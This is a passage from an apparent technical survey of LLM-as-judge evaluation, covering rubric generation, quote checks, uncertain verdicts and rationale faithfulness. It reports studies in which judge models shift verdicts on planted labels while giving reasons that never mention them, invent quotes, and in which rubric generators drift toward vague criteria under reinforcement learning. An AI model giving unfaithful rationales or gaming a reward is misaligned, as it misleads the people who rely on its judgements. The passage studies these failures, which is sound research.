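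It may still have learned to look for differences. If both letters in a training pair omit the Friday deadline, or both include it, comparing them gives no reason to write C2. Yet C2 covers one of the tenant's most important requests, and a third letter might well get it wrong.

Liu and Wang looked for this effect by comparing generated rubrics with RubricBench's expert rubrics, using another model to match criteria by meaning. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of expert criteria that the generator found with the share of its own criteria that matched an expert's. A perfect match scores 100. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat requests and 46.3 on requests with detailed instructions, compared with 22.8 and 32.2 for the OpenRubrics generator. This fits the idea that contrasting responses pulls rubrics away from the task, but the two systems also differ in their underlying models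 and training data. The comparison also favours ReVeR because it was trained to write rubrics from the instruction alone, as the experts did.

The strongest evidence for letting the rubric writer see responses comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, Meta, February 2026). Its method gives the rubric writer eight sample responses to the request. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, the method treats it as too broad and splits it into finer ones. It drops criteria that overlap, as well as criteria that favour a weak model's output over a strong model's, on the assumption that the strong model's output is better. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

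They tested the rubrics on 350 difficult response pairs from a benchmark called JudgeBench:

| Rubric | Accuracy with GPT-4o as judge | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written from the request and sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| The same, after splitting, filtering and weighting | 73.3% | 64.8% |

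Rubrics written from the request alone did worse than no rubric, and adding sample responses improved accuracy by 24 points for one judge and 15 for the other. The choice of samples may explain part of the gain. Half of them came from GPT-4o, which also wrote every response in the test, so the rubrics were based partly on the same kind of response they would be used to tell apart.

This method gives up some ability to rank responses. Eight capable models would probably all keep the tenant's letter under 120 words, so the splitting rule would count C1 as too broad. C1 is useless for ranking those eight letters, but the tenant asked for that limit, and a 300-word letter from a ninth model would fail it.

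Seeing responses doesn't bring every model closer to human criteria either. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) used their GER-Eval framework to have five models write criteria for four kinds of text. Adding good and bad examples to the task description raised the share of Llama 3.3's criteria that matched a human one from 73% to 94%, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 86% to 68%.

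Which approach is better depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to pick the best of several letters should probably let the rubric writer see some responses. The tenant wants to know whether the chatbot followed the request in the message, so the rubric should be based on the message. A rubric written this way is also easier to audit, since a reviewer of a response-derived rubric would need the sample responses too.

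### A fresh rubric or a locked one

A locked rubric is one that evaluators fix and version before scoring and then reuse unchanged. A housing charity might use one for every letter its chatbot writes, with criteria such as "Follows all explicit instructions" and "Has a suitable tone". The first criterion would have to cover what C1, C2 and C3 cover separately, so a verdict of "not met" wouldn't show which instruction the letter had broken.

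*RubricRAG* provides some evidence that this loss of fit matters. It tested how well several judges could tell a physician's response from a deliberately poor one at four levels of detail, from no rubric to criteria specific to each health question. The judges were most accurate with the specific criteria. With coarser criteria, they often passed both responses, producing a tie. However, the poor responses came from a model told to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, so they may have been unusually easy to catch with specific criteria. Skalnes and colleagues also question whether this method reliably produces a good and a bad response. In their version of the test, the physician's response scored higher only about 60% of the time, even under the physicians' rubrics.

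The case for locking is that it makes scores comparable. Without it, the tenant's letter might meet four of its five criteria and another user's letter four of a different five, so the scores would be equal but measure different things. A charity that tracks its chatbot from month to month couldn't tell whether a fall in scores came from worse letters or stricter rubrics.

A generator may write C4 for a request one day and leave it out for the same request the next. Researchers have paid little attention to the size of this drift. Liu and Wang sampled three rubrics for each request in their comparison with experts, but they reported averages, which hide any differences among the three. Updating the generator's underlying model could shift the rubrics further.

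Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by writing the rubric once for each request, saving it and using it for every response to that request. ReVeR works this way, and Liu and colleagues allow for saved rubrics in OpenRubrics. The judge then scores two letters for the same tenant on the same five criteria, no matter which model wrote them or when it scores them. Saving the rubric doesn't make scores comparable between tenants.

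*Support Vector Rubrics* describes a compromise in which a system learns a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria from preference data and then freezes it, so each criterion's wording stays the same across cases. For each new request, a small network selects the six most relevant criteria instead of a model writing new ones, and the same request always gets the same selection. A judge using these criteria chose the right response in 82.8% of RubricBench pairs, compared with 59.0% when it wrote its own rubric for each request.

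The result is impressive but depends heavily on the weights the system learned for the criteria. When the researchers gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%. An auditor can read the criteria but would have to take the weights largely on trust, because the weights come from thousands of other people's preferences rather than from the request.

A fixed bank can also favour a response that does not provide what the user asked for. One user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. One response gave four bullet points of advice, and the other gave the revised text. The bank's criteria about structure and coherence favoured the advice, but the expert rubric required the revised text. A writer finds this sort of requirement by first asking what the user wants to receive.

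It seems most practical for the charity to lock a few criteria that apply to every letter, such as C5, and have a model write the rest for each request. It would then report the two groups separately and use only the locked group to track changes over time.

### How well generated rubrics match expert ones

Most researchers assess generated rubrics by comparing them with rubrics that experts wrote for the same request. In *RubricRAG*, the fairly small model Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions. It missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria had no close counterpart in the physicians' rubric. When the model first saw physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, these figures fell to 41% and 42%. The examples also made it repeat itself more, raising the share of overlapping pairs of criteria from 13% to 17%.

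The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is misleading because a criterion can be sensible even if no physician wrote it. The share of unmatched criteria also depends on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. It fell from 56% to 9% with a looser threshold.

One of the questions came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The rubric the model wrote unaided covered urgent transfer and warning signs but left out the physicians' criteria on first aid while waiting, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby.

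The rubric also had a more basic mistake in that "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" carried minus two points, so a judge that applied it literally would penalise a response for being careful. Several other criteria had the same fault. This may help explain why responses written by physicians averaged slightly below zero with the model's unaided rubrics but 0.37 with the physicians' own.

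Expert rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. In one RubricBench case, a user wants a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. The expert rubric also requires a continuous paragraph without bullet points, which the user never mentioned. A generator that followed the request strictly would lose marks for omitting this criterion. The comparison is also unstable. Skalnes and colleagues found that the similarity score for the same rubrics could be about 0.5 or as low as 0.1, depending on how they defined a match.

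Siro and colleagues tested whether different models could apply the same generated criteria consistently. For casual conversation, five models that used Llama's criteria agreed well, with intraclass correlations between 0.73 and 0.81. For summaries of biomedical papers, the correlations were all below 0.2. The generated criteria may not be the main problem, because the models' scores for these summaries also correlated weakly with human scores (0.30 at best) when the models used human-written criteria. These models date from 2024, and they wrote one set of criteria for each dataset instead of one for each case, so the results are better evidence about the effect of subject matter than about current rubric writers.

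### Whether generated rubrics lead to the right verdicts

Overlap with an expert's wording matters less if the generated rubric leads to the same decisions. *Support Vector Rubrics* tests this by giving the same judge different rubrics. With expert rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right response in 83.1% of RubricBench pairs, 24 points more than with its own rubrics. Stronger models barely narrowed the gap. GPT-5.4 reached 60.3% with its own rubrics.

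RubricBench deliberately includes pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. It is still striking because the experts worked from the instruction alone, which means the request contained enough information for a much better rubric and the models didn't use it. RubricBench attributes this to models' tendency to describe good responses in general terms, such as clarity and completeness, which fit both responses in a close pair.

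Skalnes and colleagues use a different test, which they call interventional transfer. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's responses to 105 HealthBench questions and had the same model edit each one as little as needed to pass every criterion in a generated rubric. Then they checked whether the edited response also did better on the physicians' rubric. They repeated this with edits that made the response fail every criterion, and with the rubrics' roles swapped. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote the generated rubrics.

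Failures on the generated rubric carried over to the physicians' criteria more than successes did. When a response failed the generated rubric, it also lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria it had previously met. Passing the whole generated rubric led to a statistically significant gain only for Opus-5's rubrics, and even then the response met just 11% of the physicians' criteria it had previously missed.

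Editing responses to address one criterion at a time gave similar results. When an edit made a response meet a criterion it had failed in a generated rubric, the response did not improve by the physicians' standards in 82% to 87% of cases. This may be partly because a strong model's response already meets the obvious requirements and lacks only the kind of detail on which two rubric writers are likely to differ.

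If this holds for letters, a letter that fails C1 to C5 is almost certainly bad, but one that passes all five may still lack something a housing adviser would want. Generated rubrics would then be more useful for noticing that a chatbot has got worse than for improving a good one.

A rubric can also go wrong by containing too much. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer to a question is "Canberra" and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style meets two of the three criteria and beats a plain correct answer, which meets only one.

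Yang and colleagues propose a test for whether a criterion is necessary. To apply it to C4, a model would write a letter that gives the date when the heating failed, and then edit the date out. If the first version is better, that is only weak evidence for C4, because the edit may have left the letter incomplete. The model would therefore also write the best letter it can without the date, perhaps one that describes how cold the flat is, and then edit the date in. C4 would stay in the rubric only if the version with the date is better in both comparisons.

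They also found that models are poor at spotting a bad criterion by reading it. They had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked other models which version of each rubric was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric in 40% of cases from the text alone, and in 91% when it compared responses written to satisfy each version. Human auditors may do better, but the experiment is a reason not to approve a rubric merely because each criterion sounds reasonable. A source quote helps show where a criterion came from, but a harmful criterion can also have a real quote beside it.

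### When training for accuracy makes rubrics less faithful

After the first round of training, Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's generator further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from a reward. A rubric earned a reward of 1 if it led the judge to score the preferred response strictly higher, and 0 otherwise. The generator still saw only the request. The results moved in opposite directions:

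| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of eleven sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Match with expert rubrics, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert rubrics, detailed instructions (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Share of hard rules, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of hard rules, detailed instructions | 66.1% | 52.5% |

The lack of reward for ties explains much of this. Two responses often meet the same hard rules, but they seldom get exactly the same score out of 100 on a principle, so adding principles is an easy way to avoid ties. On requests with detailed instructions, the share of ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4%. But after reinforcement learning, the system picked the right response in 77.1% of the pairs that hard rules decided and only 46.5% of those that principles decided.

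The criteria that disappeared included explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters, and more general criteria replaced them. In chat rubrics, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, and the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. For the tenant, the equivalent would be replacing C1 with "Is concise and well organised".

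Strict matching may explain some of the drop in F1. For the request "how to drink water", the later rubric was more detailed and stayed on topic, but the matching model counted only one of its criteria as equivalent to an expert's, compared with three from the earlier rubric. Liu and Wang also trained each model only once.

A simpler measure that doesn't rely on the matching model also suggests that rubrics became less faithful after reinforcement learning. The share of content words in hard rules for chat requests that also appeared in the request fell from 27.6% before training to 24.1% after. For principles, it fell from 10.0% to 7.7%. Criteria that share fewer words with the request are probably harder to support with a source quote, so this kind of training could also make rubrics harder to audit. Preference accuracy improved, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed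 these declines.

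## Verbatim quotes as evidence

The source quote for C3, "don't threaten legal action", shows why the criterion applies, but not whether Response A meets it. To decide that, the judge needs a response quote, a passage from the letter itself such as "I will have to consider my options."

Source quotes and response quotes come from different texts, so code should search for each quote only in the text it is supposed to come from. Suppose a letter leaves out the deadline, and the judge cites "by Friday" as proof that the letter meets C2. If code searched the whole prompt, it would find those words in the tenant's message and accept the quote. Code needs to check source quotes only once, when the model writes the rubric, but it must check response quotes for every response.

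### The quote check

A basic quote check works like this:

1. Before judging starts, code splits the text into numbered units, usually sentences, and shows the judge the numbers.
2. The judge returns a verdict, a quote q and the number k of the unit that contains it.
3. Code normalises the quote and unit k in the same way, for example by reducing repeated spaces to one and turning curly quotation marks into straight ones.
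4. Code searches for the normalised quote inside the normalised unit.
5. If it finds the quote, and the quote is not empty, the result is a pass. Otherwise it is a fail.
6. After a fail, the system asks the judge for the quote again. If the new quote fails too, the system records "check failed" for that criterion and refers it to a person.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

V(q, uₖ) = 1 if norm(q) is not empty and occurs in norm(uₖ), and 0 otherwise

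These three steps don't use a language model, so anyone with the text, the quote and the code can repeat them and get the same result.

Step 6 treats a failed check as a system error because the judge made the mistake, so the chatbot's letter should not lose marks. Nagl similarly argues that an exam grading system must keep "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed" separate, even for yes-or-no criteria. If a system recorded failed checks as "not met", readers could not tell from the scores whether the letter or the quotation was bad.

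### How often judges misquote

A strict search rejects many honest quotes. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian benchmark that tests language models against professional codes of ethics, requires its judge to quote the answer whenever it finds that the answer broke a prohibition. The judge did this 1,343 times:

| The quoted passage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs word for word | 837 | 62.3% |
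| Occurs, but the judge left out formatting symbols | 288 | 21.4% |
| Occurs in a shortened or reordered form | 133 | 9.9% |
| Does not occur in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

The benchmark's preset target was a 95% pass rate, counting only exact matches, and the judge missed it by a wide margin. Most of the shortfall came from markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for bold text and headings. The judge left these symbols out of its quotes, so the search found no match. Even with the most lenient counting, the pass rate was 93.7%.

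The last row is the closest figure to a rate of invented quotes, about one in 16. The judge's verdicts were very stable, so stable verdicts don't guarantee that the quotes are real. Three further runs on 300 records all gave the same verdicts, which matched the original verdicts on 298 records.

Evaluators can recover many of the honest quotes by normalising more. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether models can back up clinical claims with quotes from medical guidelines, accepts three kinds of match:

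- An exact match has the same characters as the source.
- A normalised match ignores capital letters, spacing, list bullets, table markup, the guideline's reference markers, and differences between types of dash or quotation mark.
- An elided match contains an ellipsis. The fragments on either side must occur in the source in the same order, and at least two fragments must have ten or more characters.

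Elided matches are risky because an ellipsis can remove a word that changes the meaning. If a letter says "This letter is not a threat of legal action", a judge could quote it as "This letter is … a threat of legal action", and the quote would pass. For verdicts on a short letter, accepting only exact and normalised matches is safer, and the judge can always copy the whole sentence.

### How RULERS uses quotes

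*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, released January 2026 and since revised) presents the most developed system of this kind. The system scores student essays, summaries and short texts written from data, and in most of the paper's tests it agreed with human scores better than a holistic judge did.

A language model first turns the human rubric into a fixed file, called a bundle. For the essays, the bundle has four traits, such as organisation and use of evidence, and 20 checklist items. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2. The bundle also contains rules about the evidence the judge must provide.

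Code then computes the bundle's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Each scoring prompt includes the hash, so an auditor can confirm that the judge used the same rubric for every essay. The hash can't show whether the rubric is good, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking may preserve a flawed one.

In the revised version, each checklist item has a type that determines the evidence:

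| Type of item | Typical use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local quote | A claim, an example or a grammar error | A quote from one sentence |
| Span | Coherence or the development of an argument | A paragraph, with a supporting quote from it |
| Global diagnostic | Tone or overall flow | A short statement about the whole text, with representative passages |
| Weakly groundable | Subjective or implicit qualities | Lower confidence, or a flag for human review |

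In the tenant's rubric, C2 would be a local-quote item, because one sentence can contain the request for a repair by Friday. C5, which covers tone, would be a global diagnostic.

An item's type seems to depend partly on chance. When GPT-4o compiled the summary rubric three times, it labelled an average of 11.7 of the 20 items as local-quote items, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The same quality might therefore need a quote from a single sentence in one bundle and only a general statement in another, and locking keeps whichever bundle the evaluators got.

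The check V in RULERS requires the quote to occur word for word in the sentence the judge cites. In the January version, each trait also needs a minimum number of valid quotes, m. If the judge supplies fewer, code caps the score for that trait:

sₖ ← min(sₖ, τ − 1)

Here sₖ is the score for trait k and τ is the threshold for a high score. The cap prevents any essay from getting a high score without checkable evidence, but a student can also lose marks because the judge dropped a comma while copying. Hong and colleagues recognise that strict matching can reject valid passages and so lower scores. Recording a failed check as a system error would avoid the problem.

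Their measure of auditability is the share of cited evidence that passes the check:

audit rate = valid pieces of evidence / all pieces of evidence cited

The paper reports this rate only for one worked example, an essay urging readers to join a volunteer programme, where all eight pieces of evidence passed. It doesn't report the rate for any of its datasets, so readers can't tell how often the four judge models misquote.

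The example shows both the value and the weakness of the measure. To support its verdict on spelling and grammar, the judge quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime" with the misspelling intact. A check that corrected spelling before searching would have removed the error that the quote was meant to show. For the item on whether the essay orders its reasons coherently, the judge quoted a sentence saying that people should join "for a few different reasons". The measure counts this as valid evidence, although the sentence only announces the reasons and doesn't show their order. One of the eight pieces, an item on readability, also appears to have a comment but no quote.

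### Whether quotes improve the scores

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of evidence by removing it and measuring how well the scores still agreed with human ones. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, and the judge in the January test was GPT-4o-mini. The revised figures are available here for two datasets and the January figures for the other two:

| Dataset | With evidence | Without | Drop | Standard error |
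|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, student essays (revised) | 0.7077 | 0.6833 | 0.0244 | 0.0058 |
| WebNLG, texts written from data (revised) | 0.6135 | 0.5613 | 0.0522 | 0.0294 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English (January) | 0.5206 | 0.4696 | 0.0510 | 0.0203 |
| SummHF, summaries (January) | 0.3367 | 0.3276 | 0.0091 | 0.0305 |

The standard errors are for the full system in the revised version. They indicate how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of texts.

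Agreement fell on all four datasets, but only the drop on ASAP 2.0 is clearly larger than the uncertainty. If the scores with and without evidence have independent errors of about the same size, the standard error of each difference is about 1.4 times the figure in the last column. The drop is then about 3 standard errors on ASAP 2.0, 1.8 on DREsS, 1.3 on WebNLG and 0.2 on SummHF. This calculation is rough, and a paired comparison would probably be more sensitive because both conditions used the same texts.

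The ASAP 2.0 result is the clearest partly because that test has 7,421 essays, compared with 611 texts for WebNLG. The effect is much smaller than that of calibration, the step that maps the judge's scores onto the human scale. In the January version, removing calibration lowered agreement on ASAP 2.0 from 0.7276 to 0.2643, while removing the evidence check and its cap lowered it to 0.6904.

The judges in the main experiments were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Newer models probably copy text more accurately, but an evidence rule may also help them less. The better reason to require quotes is that people can check them, which an agreement score doesn't measure.

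### What a real quote can't show

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. Searching a legal database can catch most such errors, much as a quote check catches an invented quote. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) studied a harder problem, real citations that don't support the claim. Verma took genuine citations and either replaced the case or changed only the page number, then asked 14 model configurations to find the errors.

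The models caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. When they missed an error, they had accepted a page because it was on the right topic. Even GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

An evaluator who asks a second model whether a quote supports a verdict may run into the same problem. For C2, such a model might accept "I have been without heating since last Friday", which mentions heating and Friday but sets no deadline. The task may be easier than Verma's because a quote is much shorter than a page, but it still requires a judgement that code can't make. A real quote also doesn't prove that the passage influenced the judge's verdict.

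Some verdicts have no passage to quote. A judge can quote the sentence in which a letter asks for a repair by Friday, but if the request is missing, a reader has to go through the whole letter to confirm the omission. With a prohibition such as C3, a single sentence can prove that the letter contains a threat, while a reader has to check every sentence to confirm a verdict of "met". *TenetBench* requires a quote in the case where one can serve as proof, since its judge must quote the answer when it finds a violation of a prohibition.

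When the judge marks a prohibition as "met", it can at least quote the passage that comes closest to breaking it, so that the reader can check the most doubtful sentence first. For a 96-word letter, the judge could also give a separate decision for each numbered sentence, though this would be tedious for a long report.

A similar problem arises when a judge quotes a passage as evidence for a quality of the whole text. It might quote "I would be grateful" to show that a letter's tone is suitable, but the rest of the letter could be insulting. The global diagnostics in RULERS help by allowing several passages, but the judge still chooses which ones to quote.

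A judge's choice of quote can hide evidence against its verdict. A letter might begin "I don't want to involve lawyers" and end "but mine has already drafted the claim." A judge that quotes only the opening can mark a criterion against legal threats as "met" and support it with a real quote. One possible safeguard is to require the judge to quote the strongest passage for and against its verdict. The reader would then see the ending too, if the judge noticed and copied it.

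Results from the January version of RULERS suggest that working only from selected passages can also harm the scores. One of Hong and colleagues' baselines, AutoScore, has one model extract evidence and another score it without seeing the full text. With all four models, AutoScore agreed with human scores less than a holistic judge did on essays by learners of English. With GPT-4o-mini, its kappa was 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the holistic judge. AutoScore did slightly better than the holistic judge on summaries, so the loss may depend on the task. It still seems wise to let the judge read the whole response and use quotes to support its verdict.

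### The verdict on C3

For Response A, the judge could return this record:

| Field | Content | Quote check |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | C3. It contains no threat of legal action | |
| Source quote | "don't threaten legal action" | Pass |
| Response quote | "I will have to consider my options" | Pass |
| Verdict | Met | |

Both quotes would still pass the check if the verdict were "not met". The check confirms what the tenant and the chatbot wrote, but the dispute is about what the chatbot's words mean.

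A judge could reasonably answer "not met". The full sentence begins "If it is not fixed by then", so it implies a consequence for missing the deadline without stating it, as threats often do. A landlord will know that legal action is one of the tenant's options.

On the other hand, the sentence doesn't mention a court, a lawyer or a claim. The tenant could also complain to the council, buy a heater or move out. The instruction ruled out threats of legal action, not firmness. "Met" therefore seems the better verdict, but only narrowly. "Not met" would be right if the tenant wanted to avoid anything the landlord could take as a legal threat, and the message doesn't make clear whether they did.

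An evaluator could try to remove the doubt by rewriting C3 as "Does not mention courts, lawyers or legal claims". This version would be easier to apply, but it would allow any threat that avoids those words. Changing C3 after reading Response A would also tailor the criterion to that letter. Nagl recommends that an examiner who finds a defect in a rubric document the correction in a new version and regrade every exam on the changed criteria. An evaluator who rewrites C3 should likewise rescore every letter written for the same request.

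### Using code where words can be counted

The judge doesn't need to quote anything to apply C1, because code can count the words in Response A, get 96 and return "met". The evaluator first has to decide whether the word count includes the greeting and signature, and anyone can inspect that decision in the code.

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides grading between code and an LLM judge for 200 office and coding tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions with an AI agent. Code runs 1,257 checks, about six per task. Most test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. The LLM judge scores qualities that code can't measure, such as a report's readability, and gives supporting evidence for each criterion.

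Code is a poor choice when the meaning of a word matters. A search for "Friday" would accept the letter that mentions last Friday and sets no deadline, and would reject a letter that asks for a repair by the correct date without naming the day. C2 is better left to the judge, with code checking the quote.

### Further checks on the quoted passage

Code can sometimes reject a quote that is real but plainly unsuitable. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this in an audit of how much the publishers of 26 code-writing AI models disclose about matters such as consent, wages and emissions. For each document and topic, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions, from whether the document mentions the topic to whether it provides something a reader can verify. Each "yes" needed a snippet from the document, and the score was the number of consecutive "yes" answers, starting from the first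 question.

Code first checked that all 2,589 snippets occurred in the text the model had received. It then applied four more checks to the 1,293 snippets that supported the three stricter questions. These checks flag:

- snippets from sections about how to use the model
- snippets from entries in a list of references
- self-references offered as proof that the publisher had acknowledged its sources
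- snippets that supposedly point to something verifiable but contain no concrete link, identifier or figure

A similar rule for the tenant's letter could reject any quote from the greeting or signature as evidence for C2.

When a snippet fails, ES-Trace changes the answer to "no". This is reasonable for the four extra checks, since a reference entry about emissions doesn't disclose any emissions. It is harder to justify when the snippet doesn't occur in the document, since the document then loses a point because the model misquoted it.

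In practice, all the checks together changed only 6 of 1,447 scores, so invented snippets must have been much rarer than in *TenetBench*. The two projects used different kinds of text and may have matched quotes differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which judge is better.

People sometimes disagreed with scores that had passed the checks. Xu, Wang and Tan had human annotators score 230 of the document-topic pairs. The checks on the snippets had not changed any of the model's scores for these pairs, but the model's score exactly matched the human one in only about 76% of cases, after weighting the sample to represent the full set. Some of the disagreements were probably close calls, because two annotators who scored the same 80 pairs matched each other on 79% of them.

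### When the judge cannot assess a criterion

Sometimes the judge lacks the material it needs for a verdict. If the saved copy of a letter breaks off before any mention of a deadline, it doesn't show whether the complete letter included a request for a repair by Friday. If the judge has to choose between "met" and "not met" for C2, its verdict will be a guess.

Autorubric's third verdict, "cannot assess", avoids this. Rao and Callison-Burch tell the judge to use it rarely, for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text. They rule it out when the judge can make a reasonable inference or when the response fails the criterion. A complete letter without a deadline therefore gets "not met" for C2. Response A doesn't qualify for "cannot assess" on C3 either, because the judge has the whole letter and is unsure only about its meaning. If the judge can't decide between the two readings,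 Nagl's separate category "uncertain" fits better.

The evaluator also has to decide how the verdict affects the score. Autorubric offers four options. If the incomplete letter meets the other four criteria and all five have equal weight, the results are:

| Option | Treatment of C2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip (the default) | Leave it out of the total | 4 / 4 = 100% |
| Partial | Give half credit | 4.5 / 5 = 90% |
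| Zero | Give no credit | 4 / 5 = 80% |
| Fail | Treat it as a failed criterion | 4 / 5 = 80% |

The last two give the same result here. They would presumably differ for a criterion that subtracts marks, where failing would trigger the penalty.

Niu and colleagues give no credit for a criterion the judge can't assess, so that incomplete evidence can't raise a score. This suits their tasks when the agent caused the gap, for instance by producing an unreadable file, because skipping the criterion would reward the agent for hiding its weakest work. But their judge sees videos only as sampled frames. If the moment that matters falls between two frames, as it could, a zero punishes the agent for a limit of the evaluation.

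The fairest treatment depends on what caused the gap. If the chatbot stopped writing halfway through, the tenant received an incomplete letter, and the judge should mark C2 "not met". If the evaluator's software cut off the copy, the evaluator should recover the full letter and score it again. Until then, a result such as "four of four assessed criteria met, one not assessed" is more informative than 80% or 100%.

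Missing evidence can be very common when the judge works from a record of past behaviour. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI characters in a simulated family against 32 criteria, such as how they handle conflict. Two kinds of judge read recordings of the simulation and could answer "pass", "fail" or "insufficient". They answered "insufficient" in 44% and 46% of cases, often because the relevant situation had never come up. For criteria about conflict, the figures were 81% and 78%.

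A third judge joined the simulation as a family member and created the situations it needed, for example by asking another character for a favour. It reached a decision in 92% of cases and agreed with human labels in 70%, compared with 33% and 40% for the judges that only read recordings. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because Ryu and colleagues counted every "insufficient" verdict as a disagreement, even when the recording didn't contain enough evidence. Even with the extra evidence, the new judge was still unreliable, identifying only 87 of the 144 failures that humans had found.

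## Written rationales and whether they explain the verdict

The record for C3 contains two real quotes and the verdict "met", but nothing that connects the quotes to the verdict. A rationale makes that connection. For Response A, the judge could write, "The closing sentence warns of a consequence but doesn't mention a court, a lawyer or a claim." A reader who disagrees can then identify and dispute the assumption that a legal threat has to mention something legal.

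### What it means for a rationale to explain a verdict

A rationale can have three properties that are easy to confuse:

- It is consistent with the verdict if someone who read only the rationale would expect that verdict.
- It justifies the verdict if it gives a reader who knows the criterion and the letter a good reason to accept it.
- It is faithful if it reports what actually moved the judge.

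The rationale "The letter is polite throughout, so it contains no threat" is consistent with a verdict of "met" but doesn't justify it, because threats can be polite. The rationale about the closing sentence is consistent with the verdict and also justifies it.

The rationale may still be unfaithful. Suppose the evaluator's software adds the line "Written by an expert" above Response A, and the judge returns "met" with that rationale. Without the line, the same judge returns "not met" and writes that the sentence implies a consequence for missing the deadline. Both rationales are consistent with their verdicts and defensible, because C3 is a close call. But the label changed the verdict, and neither rationale mentions it. Nobody could discover this from one of the two records without an experiment that changes the label but not the letter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) makes the same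 point about judges of recorded speech, whose rationales can fit the final preference without mentioning the sound that changed it.

Consistency between a rationale and its verdict is also weak evidence that the verdict is right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators then read a sample of the judges' rationales, without the request or the responses, and identified which preference each one expressed. When the judge had disagreed with the human preference, annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human preference from 2%. A reader looking for confused rationales would therefore have missed most of these disagreements. Some of the judges' verdicts may have been reasonable, since each human preference was a label given by one annotator and reviewed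 by another person.

### What judges leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the label experiment on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels to each pair, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On the stories, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates in any of its reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier, similar study, found that judges attributed such choices to clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

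A date can be legitimate evidence about a factual answer, since a text from 1950 may be outdated. But a judge that relied on the date for that reason should have mentioned it.

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons on factual questions, although swapping those labels had no consistent effect on their choices. A reader who trusted these reasons would have suspected a racial bias that the verdicts didn't show. The same two judges mentioned dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on factual questions, but in only 0% and 5% on the stories, where swapping the dates still changed their choices by about 30 percentage points. The judges are older models, and the prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so newer judges with a different prompt may mention the cues that affect their choices more often.

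### An experiment on labels and explanations

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked more closely at whether labels change the explanations as well as the verdicts. Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- no labels
- a label attributing the first summary to a language model and the second to a traditional summarising program
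- the same labels swapped
- a credible-looking badge that carries no information
- the swapped labels, followed by the original ones

The second condition is called "truth" and the third "flip". In most of the tests, however, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so one label was false in either condition. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them to be ties and the other 92.

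The judges used three procedures. In the direct procedure, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. In the criteria procedure, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotes, without giving a verdict. The system then locked the notes, and the judge had to base its scores and ranking on them alone.

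This is how often each judge preferred the first summary, out of about 1,000 pairs, without labels and with the "truth" labels:

| Judge | Direct: without / with | Criteria: without / with | Proof-Before-Preference: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 / 1,000 | 97 / 680 | 34 / 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 / 860 | 110 / 660 | 37 / 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 / 1,000 | 206 / 920 | 93 / 90 |
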